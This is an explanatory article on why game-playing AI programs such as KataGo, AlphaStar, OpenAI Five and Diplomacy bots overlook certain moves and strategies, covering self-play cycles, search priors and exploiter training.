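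Games where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A are called non-transitive. In such games, a win against the current version does not guarantee a win against earlier versions, let alone against an unfamiliar opponent. If each new version scores 0.745 against the one before, the Elo formula gives it about 186 more points, so three updates around such a cycle would raise the program's rating by about 560 points without making it any stronger.

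Go is much less circular than rock-paper-scissors, because a player who reads the board better will beat most opponents. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo Zero learned smoothly, without the oscillation or forgetting that earlier research had suggested. It also won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, so its improvement was not limited to games against itself.

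Rating each version of a program against its predecessor can hide smaller drops in strength. Tian and colleagues rated versions of ELF OpenGo this way, and the ratings rose fairly steadily. They then had all the versions play one another and used Nash averaging, which rates each version by how well it does against an equilibrium mixture of the whole set. This second rating fell noticeably between 300,000 and 400,000 training batches, while the first showed little sign of a problem. The program had probably become weaker against some of its earlier versions while still beating its immediate predecessor. This doesn't show that it cycled all the way back to an earlier way of playing.

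A common remedy is to keep some older versions as opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that faces its rock, paper and scissors versions equally often gains nothing by favouring any one option. An old method called fictitious play trains each new version against the average of all the earlier ones. In two-player games where one side wins what the other loses, the average of all the versions approaches an equilibrium, although the latest version may still cycle through the same strategies.

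Training against old versions can only bring back strategies that the program once used. An attack that no version ever tried will be missing, however many versions are saved.

### Choosing opponents in Big 2

Practice against older versions also has a drawback, because the program spends part of its training beating opponents it can already beat. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) compared three choices of opponent in Big 2, a card game where four players race to get rid of their cards. One program trained against its current self, another against saved earlier versions ("checkpoints"), and a third against Smart, a fixed set of hand-written rules.

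Patwa repeated the comparison with two learning methods. PPO raises the probability of moves that turned out better than expected. Monte Carlo Q learns to predict the final score each move leads to. Each program trained for 320,000 games and then played 1,000 games against each of three kinds of opponent: random players, greedy players who always play their weakest legal cards, and Smart. The table shows the percentage of games won. With four players, 25% is average.

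| Learning method and training opponent | Random | Greedy | Smart |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO, current self | 90.1 | 64.8 | 43.5 |
| PPO, checkpoints | 88.7 | 61.6 | 40.6 |
| PPO, Smart only | 83.9 | 55.4 | 37.8 |
| Monte Carlo Q, current self | 80.5 | 50.2 | 32.5 |
| Monte Carlo Q, checkpoints | 75.4 | 44.1 | 28.8 |
| Monte Carlo Q, Smart only | 77.9 | 46.7 | 29.9 |

Learners that practised against their current selves did best in every test. They even did better against Smart than learners that had practised against it. Patwa suggests that Smart, which always makes the same move in the same situation, keeps leading games into the same small set of positions, so the learner sees too little of the rest of the game.

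The programs also differed in how many decisions they learned from, which could explain part of this. The self-play program controlled all four players and learned from all their decisions. The program trained against Smart controlled only one player, so the same number of games gave it roughly a quarter as many decisions to learn from. A fairer comparison would match the number of decisions.

The difference between training against current and older opponents is also small. With 1,000 test games, each percentage against Smart is uncertain by about three points, as much as PPO's 2.9-point advantage. Patwa trained each program only once, so a second run might change the order. He also notes that older opponents might improve robustness over longer training. None of the test opponents searched for weaknesses in the programs, so the percentages measure general strength, not whether blind spots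 remain.

### Dota 2

In 2017, OpenAI trained a bot to play a one-on-one version of Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five each defend a base. The bot beat leading professionals. At that year's International, the game's world championship, OpenAI let other people play against it and look for weaknesses, and some of them won with odd tactics.

One of these tactics used creeps, small computer-controlled units that march towards the enemy base. The human player repeatedly lured the bot's creeps into a chase around the map while the player's own creeps wore down the tower defending the bot's side. The bot had become very good at the ordinary duel, but two copies of it would have had little reason to use this tactic against each other.

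*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that played the five-a-side game. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The researchers also randomised parts of the game, including which heroes (the characters players control) took part and which items they bought. They considered this variety necessary for handling the range of strategies people use.

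This randomisation covered only what the researchers chose to vary. The opponent in every game was still a current or earlier version of the same program. The researchers also limited the game, allowing only 17 of the 117 heroes and removing items that let a player control several units at once.

Early versions of OpenAI Five tended to seek large group fights. They often won quickly if they got ahead, but when the other team avoided fighting, they fell far behind and lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes. A likely reason is that their training opponents were just as prone to fighting. In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost to two teams of top players at the International, in games that lasted about 52 and 46 minutes. Later versions learned to avoid fights and gather resources when they were behind.

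In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Berner and colleagues recognised that this did not show the system could handle everything people might try, so they opened it to the public for four days to find out whether unusual play could beat it consistently. It won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams.

That figure includes 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, some of them before play had properly begun. Without these, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. Most teams had only a few attempts, while the people who beat the 2017 bot with odd tactics needed to find only one that worked. Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI Five, winning 42 games between them, so at least one team won more than once. Any team that did so may have found a tactic that worked repeatedly, or may just have been very good at Dota.

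## How does search leave some moves unexamined?

A program can overlook moves because of how it searches, as well as because of gaps in its training data. Monte Carlo tree search gives most legal moves few visits or none, even in positions the program has practised many times. If AlphaGo Zero had shared its 1,600 visits equally among the points of an empty Go board, each would have received four or five, and the search could not have looked far ahead. The search instead uses a formula to allocate visits, and we can use the same formula to estimate how low a good move's prior must be before the program misses it.

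### The selection rule

At each position in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest score. In programs modelled on AlphaZero, the score of a move $a$ is

$$V(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

$V(a)$ is the average of the value estimates the search has collected through that move. The usual scale runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a difference of 0.2 is ten percentage points of winning chance. $P(a)$ is the move's prior, $N(a)$ is its number of visits, and $N$ is the total number of visits to all the moves in that position. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the second part, and Wu used 1.1 in KataGo.

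The second part of the score is a bonus for moves that the search has hardly examined. A move's bonus grows as the search visits other moves and shrinks each time the search visits that move. The bonus is also proportional to the prior, so if two moves have had the same number of visits, one with a tenth of the other's prior gets a tenth of the bonus.

A move with no visits has no average value, so the program has to assume one. KataGo starts with the average value of the position before the move and subtracts up to 0.2. It subtracts the most when the moves it has already tried hold nearly all of the prior.

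Suppose that $c$ is 1.5, that one favourite move has received every visit so far, and that an unvisited move's assumed value is 0.2 below the favourite's. The unvisited move gets its first visit when its bonus makes up the difference:

$$1.5 \times P \times \sqrt{N} = 0.2, \quad\text{so}\quad N = \left(\frac{0.2}{1.5\,P}\right)^2$$

The search first tries a move with a prior of 0.01 after about 180 visits. Dividing the prior by 100, to 0.0001, multiplies the wait by 10,000, to about 1.8 million visits.

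This calculation leaves out the favourite's own bonus and treats its value as fixed. If the favourite had a prior of 0.9, including its bonus would raise the first figure from 180 to about 330 but would barely change the second. The value assigned to unvisited moves matters much more. If the program gave them the same value as the favourite, the move with a prior of 0.0001 would get its first visit after about 9,000 visits instead of 1.8 million.

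Doubling $c$ would cut both waits to a quarter, but the search would then spend more visits on bad moves in every position.

The figures also count only visits to the position where the move is available. If that position is a few moves ahead and receives 1% of the search, the search first tries the move with a prior of 0.01 after about 18,000 visits in total. Tactics that need two unusual moves take even longer to find. Suppose each has a prior of 0.01, the opponent has only one sensible reply in between, and the position looks 0.2 worse until the player has made both moves. By the same formula, the search first tries the second move after about 5.7 million visits.

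### Why a low prior tends to stay low

The policy network trains to match how often the search visits each move, so an unvisited move has a training target of 0, even if it would have won the game.

KataGo's thorough training searches used 600 to 1,000 visits. Without noise, a move with a prior of 0.0001 would get none of them, even if its assumed value equalled that of the favourite move. Training on a target of 0 then lowers the prior, though only slightly because it is already close to 0, and nothing in that position raises it again.

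The same process can promote a good move quickly once the search has examined it. A move might start with a prior of 0.02 and receive 10% of the visits because its results are good. The next network's prior for it moves towards 0.1, so the next search reaches it sooner and examines it further. After several rounds it may be the favourite. Two equally good moves can therefore end up with very different priors because only one got a few early visits.

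Search changes the priors only where it finds differences in value. Wu notes that if every move had the same value, this formula would distribute visits roughly in proportion to the priors, and the training target would repeat them. In informal tests, formulas without this property could disrupt training even when they made the program stronger in matches. Developers therefore can't assume that a wider search will produce better training targets.

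A network can still learn about a move that its search ignores in one position, because it uses the same weights for every position. If the move works in many similar positions and the search finds it in some of them, the network may assign it a higher prior in the others too. This is less likely to help when the move is good only in a rare kind of position, for which there is already little training data.

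### Noise and forced visits

During training, AlphaZero and KataGo add noise to the priors, which can interrupt this loop. At the start of a search, KataGo multiplies each move's prior by 0.75 and adds 0.25 times a random number. These random numbers sum to 1 over the legal moves, and a few moves get most of the total. On an empty board, the noise adds at least 0.01 to about seven of the 361 points each turn, so any given point gains that much about once in fifty turns.

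In the worked example, a boost of 0.01 would reduce the wait for a first visit from 1.8 million visits to fewer than 180. When KataGo adds noise, it also stops subtracting from the assumed value of unvisited moves, which shortens the wait further.

The noise affects only the moves available in the current position, not the replies deeper in the tree. If White has a strong reply with a tiny prior, the noise does not help the search find it on Black's turn. White may find it a turn later, but only if Black enters the position.

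Wu's remedy for good moves that the search tries once and then abandons was to force more visits. Once a move in the current position has received one visit, KataGo makes sure that it gets at least

$$\sqrt{2\,P\,N}$$

where $P$ is the prior with the noise included. After 800 visits, a move with a prior of 0.01 must have had at least four. Forced visits use no more than a few percent of the search.

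Most of these random moves are bad, and a network trained on the extra visits would learn to play them. KataGo therefore removes forced visits from the training target unless the selection formula would have justified them given the search results. It then drops any move left with only one visit. Bad moves searched because of the noise usually disappear from the target, while good ones keep the visits justified by their results. Wu compared networks trained with and without this procedure and found that it lowered the priors of many bad moves near the edge of the board.

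With four visits to a move, the search may find a tactic that works within a move or two, but it can't follow a long capturing race to its end.

A simpler remedy is to give every move a minimum prior, as Whittington did in his chess program by adding 0.005 to each move's prior. With $c$ at 1.5 and a gap of 0.2, the search would then try every move within about 710 visits. The added prior totals 0.15 in a chess position with 30 legal moves. On an empty Go board it would total 1.8, more than all the original priors combined, and would obscure most of what the policy network had learned.

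Raising a move's value instead of its prior does nothing until the search visits the move. In 2021, a KataGo user tried to make the program analyse standard corner moves that it overlooked. He gave a negative value to a setting that normally penalises chosen patterns, so that it would act as a bonus, but it seemed to have no effect. Wu, posting as lightvector, explained in *KataGo 1.9.0 released!* that the bonus works only if the search visits the move on its own, because KataGo can't detect the pattern before then.

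### Moves 37 and 78

Two moves from AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol show why it matters whether the move with the low prior is the system's own or its opponent's. In the second game, AlphaGo surprised professional commentators with move 37. In the fourth, Lee's move 78 turned a game AlphaGo had been winning, and he went on to take his only win of the match. After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing each of these moves at 1 in 10,000.

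The figures presumably came from AlphaGo's human-trained policy network, which also supplied the priors for its search.

Move 37 was one of AlphaGo's own options in the position where the whole search started, so even a small share of the visits could be enough to reveal its strength. Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must have had a very high value to overcome such a low prior. That value came partly from the value network and partly from quick simulated games that AlphaGo played to the end. The 1.8 million visits in the worked example are not an estimate for this move, because AlphaGo used different settings.

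Move 78 was the opponent's reply, so to prepare for it, AlphaGo would have had to examine it on an earlier turn. At that point the move lay deeper in the tree, and only part of the search reached the position where it could be played. Because the move had a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, the search probably explored it very little.

Once Lee had played the move, its prior no longer mattered, because AlphaGo started a new search from the resulting position. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, said during the game that AlphaGo had made its mistake on move 79, when the value network still gave it about a 70% chance of winning. The estimate did not collapse until around move 87. AlphaGo's failure to expect the move therefore can't be the whole explanation, since it also misjudged the position for several turns afterward.

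Aja Huang of the AlphaGo team said in June 2016 that they had fixed the weakness and the program would now keep its advantage after move 78. This shows that the new version could handle that position, but not how it would handle other unexpected replies.

### Traps hidden by averaging

A search can also examine the right reply and still misjudge a move, because it averages the results of good and bad replies. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) studied traps, which are moves that allow the opponent a short forced win. They found that traps are unlikely in Go but common in chess, even in games between grandmasters.

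UCT is a form of Monte Carlo tree search that Go programs used before they had policy networks. It uses no priors and tries every move in a position once before trying any of them again, so it does not skip a refutation because the move looks unlikely. When tested in chess, it still failed to recognise traps.

Suppose Black is considering a move to which White has 30 replies. Black is ahead after 29 of them, with a value of 0.5, but the other reply wins for White, with a value of −1. After one visit to each reply, the average is 0.45, so Black's losing move looks good. A minimax search would give the move a value of −1 straight away, because it evaluates each position by the best move available to the player whose turn it is.

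UCT gradually corrects the error. It chooses White's replies by how good they are for White, so a growing share of the visits goes to the winning reply and the average for Black's move falls. But the earlier results stay in that average. If Black's move has had 10,000 visits with an average of 0.4, it takes another 4,000 visits, all scoring −1, to bring the average down to 0. If the move has had a million visits with the same average, it takes another 400,000.

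Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, measured this delay in artificial games with two choices on every turn. One first move led to a forced win, while the other lost against correct play but gave better results on average. In one set of games, the winning line was short and the first few samples happened to favour the losing move. UCT needed 148 passes to settle on the winning move when the losing move's refutation was also short. When the refutation was deep in the tree, UCT needed 3,800 passes and spent the extra ones exploring the losing move.

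In another experiment, a player needed two key moves to win, and the search time grew exponentially with the depth of the second key move, multiplying by about 2.4 for every two extra levels. The opponent makes a choice on every other level, and the search has to find the winning continuation against each choice.

Ramanujan and colleagues also looked in real chess games for soft traps, which are moves that let the opponent force a large advantage but not necessarily a win. In 26 of 50 grandmaster games, they found at least one position where a search two turns deep disagreed significantly with one eight turns deep about the value of the best move. This shows how often a shallow search can be misleading, but it doesn't show that the grandmasters fell into the traps.

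In one position, Black was in check and the shallow search moved the king into the corner. White could then advance a pawn and trap Black's rook, and Black would lose at least a queen and a rook for White's queen. Black should have advanced a pawn instead. The problem appeared when two copies of the shallow program played the position out against each other. Simulated games between weak players can therefore reveal tactics that neither player sees at the start.

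In these experiments, UCT was much weaker at chess than ordinary minimax search. Even with a hand-written evaluation from GNU Chess, UCT with 50,000 passes was only about as strong as a two-turn minimax search using the same evaluation. AlphaZero later beat Stockfish with a related search guided by neural networks, so a program that uses averaging can still play excellent chess. A good value network can recognise many traps immediately, and a good policy network sends most visits to the refutation from the start. If both networks miss the refutation, its low prior delays the first visit, and averaging then delays the correction.

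### What chess engines skip

Stockfish and most other chess engines use alpha-beta search, a faster version of minimax. They search to a certain depth, then start again with a greater depth. If one reply refutes a move, they skip the other replies, because the opponent needs only one. This saves much work without changing the result, but engines also use riskier shortcuts that can change it.

In null-move pruning, the engine does a shallower search of the position as if the player to move had passed. If the player is still doing well enough after giving up a turn, the engine skips the full search, on the assumption that a real move would do at least as well.

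This assumption is wrong in zugzwang, where passing would be best. For example, suppose White has a king on f6 and a pawn on e7, and Black has a king on e8. If Black is to move, the only legal move is king to d7. White then moves the king to f7 and promotes the pawn to a queen. If Black could pass, the game would be a draw, because White would have to abandon the pawn or stalemate Black. An engine that relied on the pass would evaluate this lost position as a draw.

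Stockfish has long used two safeguards against this. It does not try the pass when the player to move has only a king and pawns, because zugzwang is most common in those endings. In deeper searches, it also checks the result of a pass with a second search that does not allow passing in the first part of the line. Zugzwang can occur with other pieces on the board, so a shallow search may still miss it.

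Engines also search some moves less deeply than others. They usually start with captures and with moves that worked well in related positions. Quiet moves, which neither capture a piece nor promote a pawn, tend to come later, and the engine first searches many of them to a reduced depth. If one turns out better than expected, the engine searches it again to full depth.

A quiet move may look useless until the search is deep enough to show its purpose. If the engine needs 16 levels to see why a move works but searches it four levels less deeply than the others, it will find the move when the main search reaches 20 levels. Near the end of a line, the engine may skip quiet moves that come late in its move ordering, but it reconsiders them as the overall depth increases. Searching a good move less deeply therefore usually delays its discovery by a few levels. In Monte Carlo tree search, a low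 enough prior can prevent a good move from being found in any practical search.

Alpha-beta search also depends on how accurately it evaluates the positions where it stops. The Stockfish project describes a training process for Stockfish 18 that can use more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero. The two engines search in very different ways, but if Leela misjudges a kind of position, Stockfish's network may learn the same error. Stockfish would then have to search deeply enough to correct it.

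### When more visits help

More visits help most when the policy network gives a good move a low prior but the value network evaluates it correctly once the search reaches it. In the worked example, suppose the move with a prior of 0.01 is valued 0.1 higher than the favourite on its first visit. The search first tries it after about 180 visits, then gives it nearly all of the following ones, and it overtakes the favourite at around 360. A program would therefore play the move with 400 visits but not with 150.

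Adding visits helps much less when the value network is also wrong. Suppose the network rates the same move 0.6 below the favourite, and its estimate improves only ten moves further into the correct line. The move gets its second visit only after the position has had about 6,400 visits, and it has had only about 25 by the time the position has had a million. Those 25 visits would have to follow the correct line almost exactly to reach the point where the estimate improves.

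Lan and colleagues found that a small amount of search can be worse than none. By adding one pointless stone, they could make KataGo choose a losing move in 16 of the 19 test games when it used no search, in all 19 with five visits, in 15 with 25 visits, and in four with 50.

Better priors also helped. Lan and colleagues noticed that the networks relied heavily on which move had been played last. They ran KataGo's network twice on each position, presenting a different move as the last one each time, and averaged the two sets of priors. Without any search, this reduced their successes from 16 games to 11, a bigger reduction than 25 visits had achieved.

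The ring attack on KataGo fits the case where the value network is wrong, because KataGo greatly overestimates the ring's safety. That would help explain why the attack still won most of its games when KataGo used 10 million visits. In Diplomacy, players have so many possible combinations of orders that programs search only a sample, and searching that sample for longer can't find a combination outside it.

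More search can make a program's decisions worse. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) presents a family of invented two-player games in which this happens to UCT-style search under a wide range of conditions. The games share some properties with chess, but we can't infer from them how often the problem occurs in chess or Go.

A person analysing a game can help the search by playing a move it overlooked. KataGo then searches from the resulting position, where the move's low prior no longer matters, and may find that the move is good. Unless it stores this result, KataGo may overlook the move again when the user returns to the earlier position.

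In October 2025, KataGo added an experimental evaluation cache that lets it reuse what it finds deeper in a line. If the search finds a good move there that was a blind spot, it becomes far more likely to solve the same tactic when the user returns to an earlier position, and it can then take the tactic into account when evaluating that position. The feature was off by default when introduced.

The cache helps most when the user already suspects that KataGo is missing something and knows where to look. It doesn't change the network, so if a similar tactic comes up in a different game, the policy network will still give the key move a low prior.

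## How does human play shape programs for StarCraft II and Diplomacy?

A Go board has only 361 points, so a program can at least list every move. In StarCraft II and Diplomacy, players often have far too many options to list. Between 2019 and 2022, leading programs for both games therefore learned from people which options were worth considering. This gave them good coverage of ordinary human play but also made them depend on what people usually do.

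### Why AlphaStar started from human games

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, construct buildings and train armies in real time. Each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. For each action, a program must choose what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to act next. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, put the number of possible combinations of these choices at about 10<sup>26</sup>.

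Aircraft in StarCraft II illustrate why trial and error isn't enough. Suppose a program has learned to fight with ground units. Aircraft might be better, but they require certain buildings and a different style of control. A program that builds aircraft and uses them badly will lose more often, so training discourages it from trying again. To discover that aircraft are useful, it would have to get a sequence of thousands of steps roughly right by chance.

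Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) had earlier trained programs to play *StarCraft II* by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program according to the rewards it receives. The programs reached novice level in small exercises but made no significant progress in the full game. OpenAI Five learned *Dota 2* without human games, but its designers had to add carefully chosen rewards.

Vinyals and colleagues first trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, to imitate people by predicting the actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They then trained it further on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. This second step raised its win rate against the game's built-in "elite" bot from 87% to 96%. On the official game server, the version trained only by imitation ranked above 84% of human players.

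The filter kept the quality of play high but removed the games of the weaker 78% of players, along with any crude tactics that only they use. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a later benchmark for learning from recorded games alone, used the same cutoff. About 20 million games were publicly available, and nearly 5 million of them came from the chosen versions of StarCraft II.

### Build orders and the penalty for drifting

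After learning to imitate human players, AlphaStar trained by playing against other versions of itself. With ordinary self-play, it could have settled on a few strategies and forgotten the rest. To prevent this, Vinyals and colleagues used human data in two more ways.

AlphaStar's network received a summary of the strategy in a human game. The summary listed the first 20 buildings and units the player made, known as the build order, and which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. In self-play, AlphaStar often received a summary drawn at random from the human games, and earned extra reward for following it. If the summary came from a game with early aircraft, the program practised early aircraft even if it would have won more often with ground units.

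DeepMind also penalised AlphaStar whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the network trained to imitate human players. AlphaStar could still learn to play differently from people if doing so won enough extra games to outweigh the penalty.

AlphaStar's developers trained reduced versions of it to measure the effect of the human data, using one map and having both players use the same race (one of the game's three factions). The table shows their Elo ratings. The third version adds reinforcement learning to imitation, and the fourth and fifth each add a further use of human data.

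| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---:|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no further training | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| Penalty for drifting from human play added | 1,400 |
| Human build orders and unit choices added | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts scores 0, the built-in "very easy" bot scores 418, and the elite bot scores 603. A lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 73%, compared with 91% in ordinary Elo.

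Human data apparently helped most when it influenced the program throughout training, rather than only at the start. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to the imitating network, so by this formula the resulting program would win about 55% of games against that network. The drift penalty then added 380 points, and the human strategies another 140.

The program trained without human data scored 149, and the very easy bot did much better against the same opponents, so the program had probably not learned basic play. Those opponents had learned from human games, so the test could have undervalued a strong but unusual style, but that is unlikely to explain a score so far below the very easy bot's. These runs were shorter than AlphaStar's full training, so they don't show that learning StarCraft without human games is impossible.

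Human data may also have stopped AlphaStar from using some of its advantages. Its controls let it select any set of units on the map more flexibly than a person can, and aim more precisely at places outside its current view. Vinyals and colleagues observed that it did not seem to use these abilities and attributed this to its training on human data. People can't do these things, so their games contain no examples of them.

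Another experiment suggests that a program can learn less about strategy when it has an easier way to improve. When the researchers removed AlphaStar's limit on actions per minute, its rating fell from 1,540 to 1,392. They suggest that its training focused more on perfecting the control of individual units and less on learning varied strategies.

### A league with opponents that look for weaknesses

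In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professionals, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and Dario "TLO" Wünsch, although TLO was not playing his usual race. This version could act more often than the final one and did not have to move a camera around the map. A prototype that used a camera later lost a game to MaNa.

MaNa repeatedly flew a transport with a few units to the edge of AlphaStar's base. Each time, the program turned its army around to defend, and the transport withdrew. This kept AlphaStar from attacking while he built a stronger army. Repeating this mistake looks like a blind spot, but it was only one game against a prototype.

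The final AlphaStar trained for 44 days in a league that grew from twelve learning programs to almost 900 saved players. Three of the twelve programs were main agents, one for each race, trained to be strong against everyone. Three main exploiters searched for ways to beat the current main agents, and six league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. An exploiter's own strategy could be easy to beat, because the exploiter only had to expose a weakness.

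When an exploiter beat its targets in more than 70% of games, or reached a time limit, the league saved a copy as a future opponent. A main exploiter then restarted from the network trained to imitate human players, and a league exploiter did so a quarter of the time. Each restart gave the exploiter a chance to find a different weakness, but it always began from human-like play.

The main agents played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against saved players, with harder opponents chosen more often. The other 15% were against exploiters and old opponents that the main agents used to beat but no longer could. The chance of selecting a saved player depended on $(1-x)^p$, where $x$ is the main agent's win rate against it and $p$ controls how strongly selection favours hard opponents. If $p$ is 2, a main agent that beats one opponent in 50% of games and another in 95% would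 face the first 100 times as often as the second.

If the main agents had chosen opponents evenly from 900 saved players, they would have faced each one in about one game in 900. A main agent could then have lost every game against one of those players with almost no effect on its average results.

In the simplified experiments, training with only main agents gave a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Some of the test opponents were league exploiters from the full training run, so practice against similar programs may account for part of the gain.

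The experiments also showed why rating alone was a poor guide. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 reached by mixing self-play with hard saved opponents. But its win rate against whichever earlier version was hardest for it to beat averaged 46% over training, compared with 71% for the mixture.

Vinyals and colleagues tested the full league's main agents against 17 programs that each followed a chosen strategy, such as an early rush. The main agents beat more of them as training went on. The programs had not played in the league, but their strategies were similar to those AlphaStar had practised using summaries of human games. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well AlphaStar handles strategies that people don't use.

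AlphaStar eventually ranked above 99.8% of players on the official server. It played on anonymous accounts, so opponents could not study it and return with a plan. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games did not directly measure how well people could exploit it in repeated play.

### SearchBot's short list

Unlike AlphaStar, programs for Diplomacy usually search ahead, and they use human games to decide what to search. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for 34 supply centres. A player wins by holding 18. Each turn, players write an order for each of their units, then reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit, or help carry an army across water (a convoy).

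Diplomacy players usually negotiate between turns, but the programs described here played a version without negotiation, called no-press. They still had to cooperate, because an attack often succeeds only if another unit supports it, and the support order must match the attack exactly.

In Diplomacy, a unit has 26 valid orders on average. If every unit had exactly 26, a player with three units would have about 17,600 possible combinations of orders, one for each unit, and a player with ten units would have about 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup>.

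In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), Gray, Lerer and colleagues introduced SearchBot, which considers only a few of the possible order sets. They trained a policy network on 46,148 human games. SearchBot uses this network to list likely order sets for each player, usually five for every unit the player controls, so 15 for three units and 50 for ten. In the example above, the list covers about one in 1,200 possible order sets for the three-unit army and one in 2.8 trillion for the ten-unit army.

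SearchBot then uses regret matching to search for an approximate equilibrium among the listed order sets. It repeatedly draws an order set for each player, calculates how much better each alternative on that player's list would have done, and plays the better alternatives more often. To estimate a result, it simulates two or three more turns with the human-trained network choosing everyone's orders, then uses a value network to predict the expected final scores.

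The short list worked well for ordinary play. In 116 anonymous games on a Diplomacy website, SearchBot scored 26.6% on average, compared with 14.3%, or one seventh, for all players. Against six copies of an older program called DipNet, SearchBot did much better than its human-trained network did alone, even when it had only two order sets to choose from.

Gray and colleagues trained the policy network only on the moves of players with above-average ratings. An earlier team had used only players who finished with at least seven supply centres. Gray and colleagues did not use this filter because a search also has to predict what losing players will do, and a network trained only on successful players would cover losing players' moves poorly.

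### How a good order set goes missing

A program can't list every order set to find the likeliest, so it draws a sample from the policy network. If the network gives an order set a probability of $p$, each draw misses it with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

If the program draws 250 order sets, a set with a probability of 0.01 will be missing from the sample about 8% of the time. A set with a probability of 0.001 will be missing 78% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.0001 about 97.5%. The program would need about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of including the set with a probability of 0.001. Even then, that set might not be likely enough to stay on the short list.

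A set of orders can be rare even if every order in it is common. If a network independently gives each of ten units the right order with a probability of 50%, it produces the whole set with a probability of $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. Real networks take the earlier orders into account when choosing each new one, which makes sensible combinations more likely, but the number of combinations still grows quickly with the number of units.

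Gray and colleagues found this problem in SearchBot's endgames. When one player was about to win, the others needed to cooperate to stop that player, but SearchBot sometimes kept attacking its potential allies. In some of these positions, the researchers confirmed that no order set on its short list could have prevented the loss. They also suggest other causes, including too little endgame data and the network's limited ability to predict how players respond to an attack.

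Diplomacy has more than 13,000 possible orders, many of which seldom appear in the human games. The network therefore received a description of each order's type and the places involved, so that it could apply what it learned about one order to similar ones. This raised its prediction accuracy from 61.3% to 62.0%.

Gray and colleagues do not report that SearchBot missed convoys, an obvious candidate for a blind spot because they require an army and one or more fleets to cooperate precisely. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion who reviewed seven of SearchBot's games, praised two of its convoys.

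The clearest oversight Goff found involved ordinary orders. Playing as Austria, SearchBot could have captured St Petersburg and won the game by attacking with one army and supporting it with three others, but it missed the chance four turns in a row. Goff thought any decent human player would have won. The review doesn't establish whether the winning orders were missing from the short list or the search rejected them.

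Gray and colleagues also invited two leading players to look for weaknesses by playing against six copies of the same program. In 35 games against each program, the players scored 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against SearchBot's human-trained network and 5.7% against SearchBot itself. Their whole score against SearchBot came from the five games they played as France.

SearchBot was too slow to train an exploiter against, so the researchers trained a faster network to imitate it. The exploiter scored at least 42% against six copies of this imitation, better than the experts did against SearchBot itself. The real SearchBot was almost certainly harder to exploit, but the experts' failure does not rule out serious weaknesses.

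### How DORA finds orders its network did not suggest

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) tried to train a program to play Diplomacy without human games. They used a position from a two-player version, France against Austria, to show how a program can miss the opponent's best reply. The program, playing France, had an army in Tyrolia, close to Austria's supply centres. It predicted a good result for France because none of the Austrian order sets in its search could both drive the army out and block its escape to the east.

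Only two of Austria's more than four million valid order sets did this, but human players quickly found them. The program lost the army because it had also ordered another unit into the only remaining place to retreat.

A search limited to the network's suggestions would keep making this mistake. Drawing 1,000 order sets at random would have less than a 1% chance of including either reply. Self-play would also train the value network to wrongly rate the position as good for France, as long as neither side found the refutation.

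Their program, DORA, starts with 250 order sets drawn from its policy network, keeps the 50 likeliest and finds an approximate equilibrium among them. It then looks for something better outside the list, in a procedure based on a method called double oracle:

1. It picks one of the likelier order sets from the equilibrium.
2. It chooses a random place on the map and gives new random orders to the player's units around it, leaving the other orders unchanged.
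3. It repeats this until it has a pool of new order sets, 1,000 during training or 10,000 in a real game.
4. It adds the best of them to the list if it improves the player's expected result by enough, then recalculates the equilibrium.

DORA repeats the procedure for both players up to a set limit. If a new order set becomes part of the equilibrium, the policy network trains on it and is more likely to suggest it next time. The final network suggested the winning Austrian reply by itself.

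Changing the orders of a few nearby units works better than choosing all the orders at random because it keeps most of a good order set intact. In tests, programs trained without added order sets had a rating of 927. Adding random order sets raised the rating to 956, while adding locally changed ones raised it to 1,023. Local changes can still miss a plan that requires changing orders in distant parts of the map at the same time.

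DORA played 26 games of two-player Diplomacy against five leading human players, including the top-ranked one. The players could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. DORA scored 87%, or 78% after an adjustment for luck.

DORA still had large weaknesses. An exploiter that started with DORA's own networks learned to beat it in 90.5% of games. This fell to 85.8% when DORA also searched for extra order sets during play. Against this version, an exploiter that could improve only its value network, and not the orders it proposed, won 60.5% of games. Much of the exploiter's advantage therefore came from learning to propose better orders.

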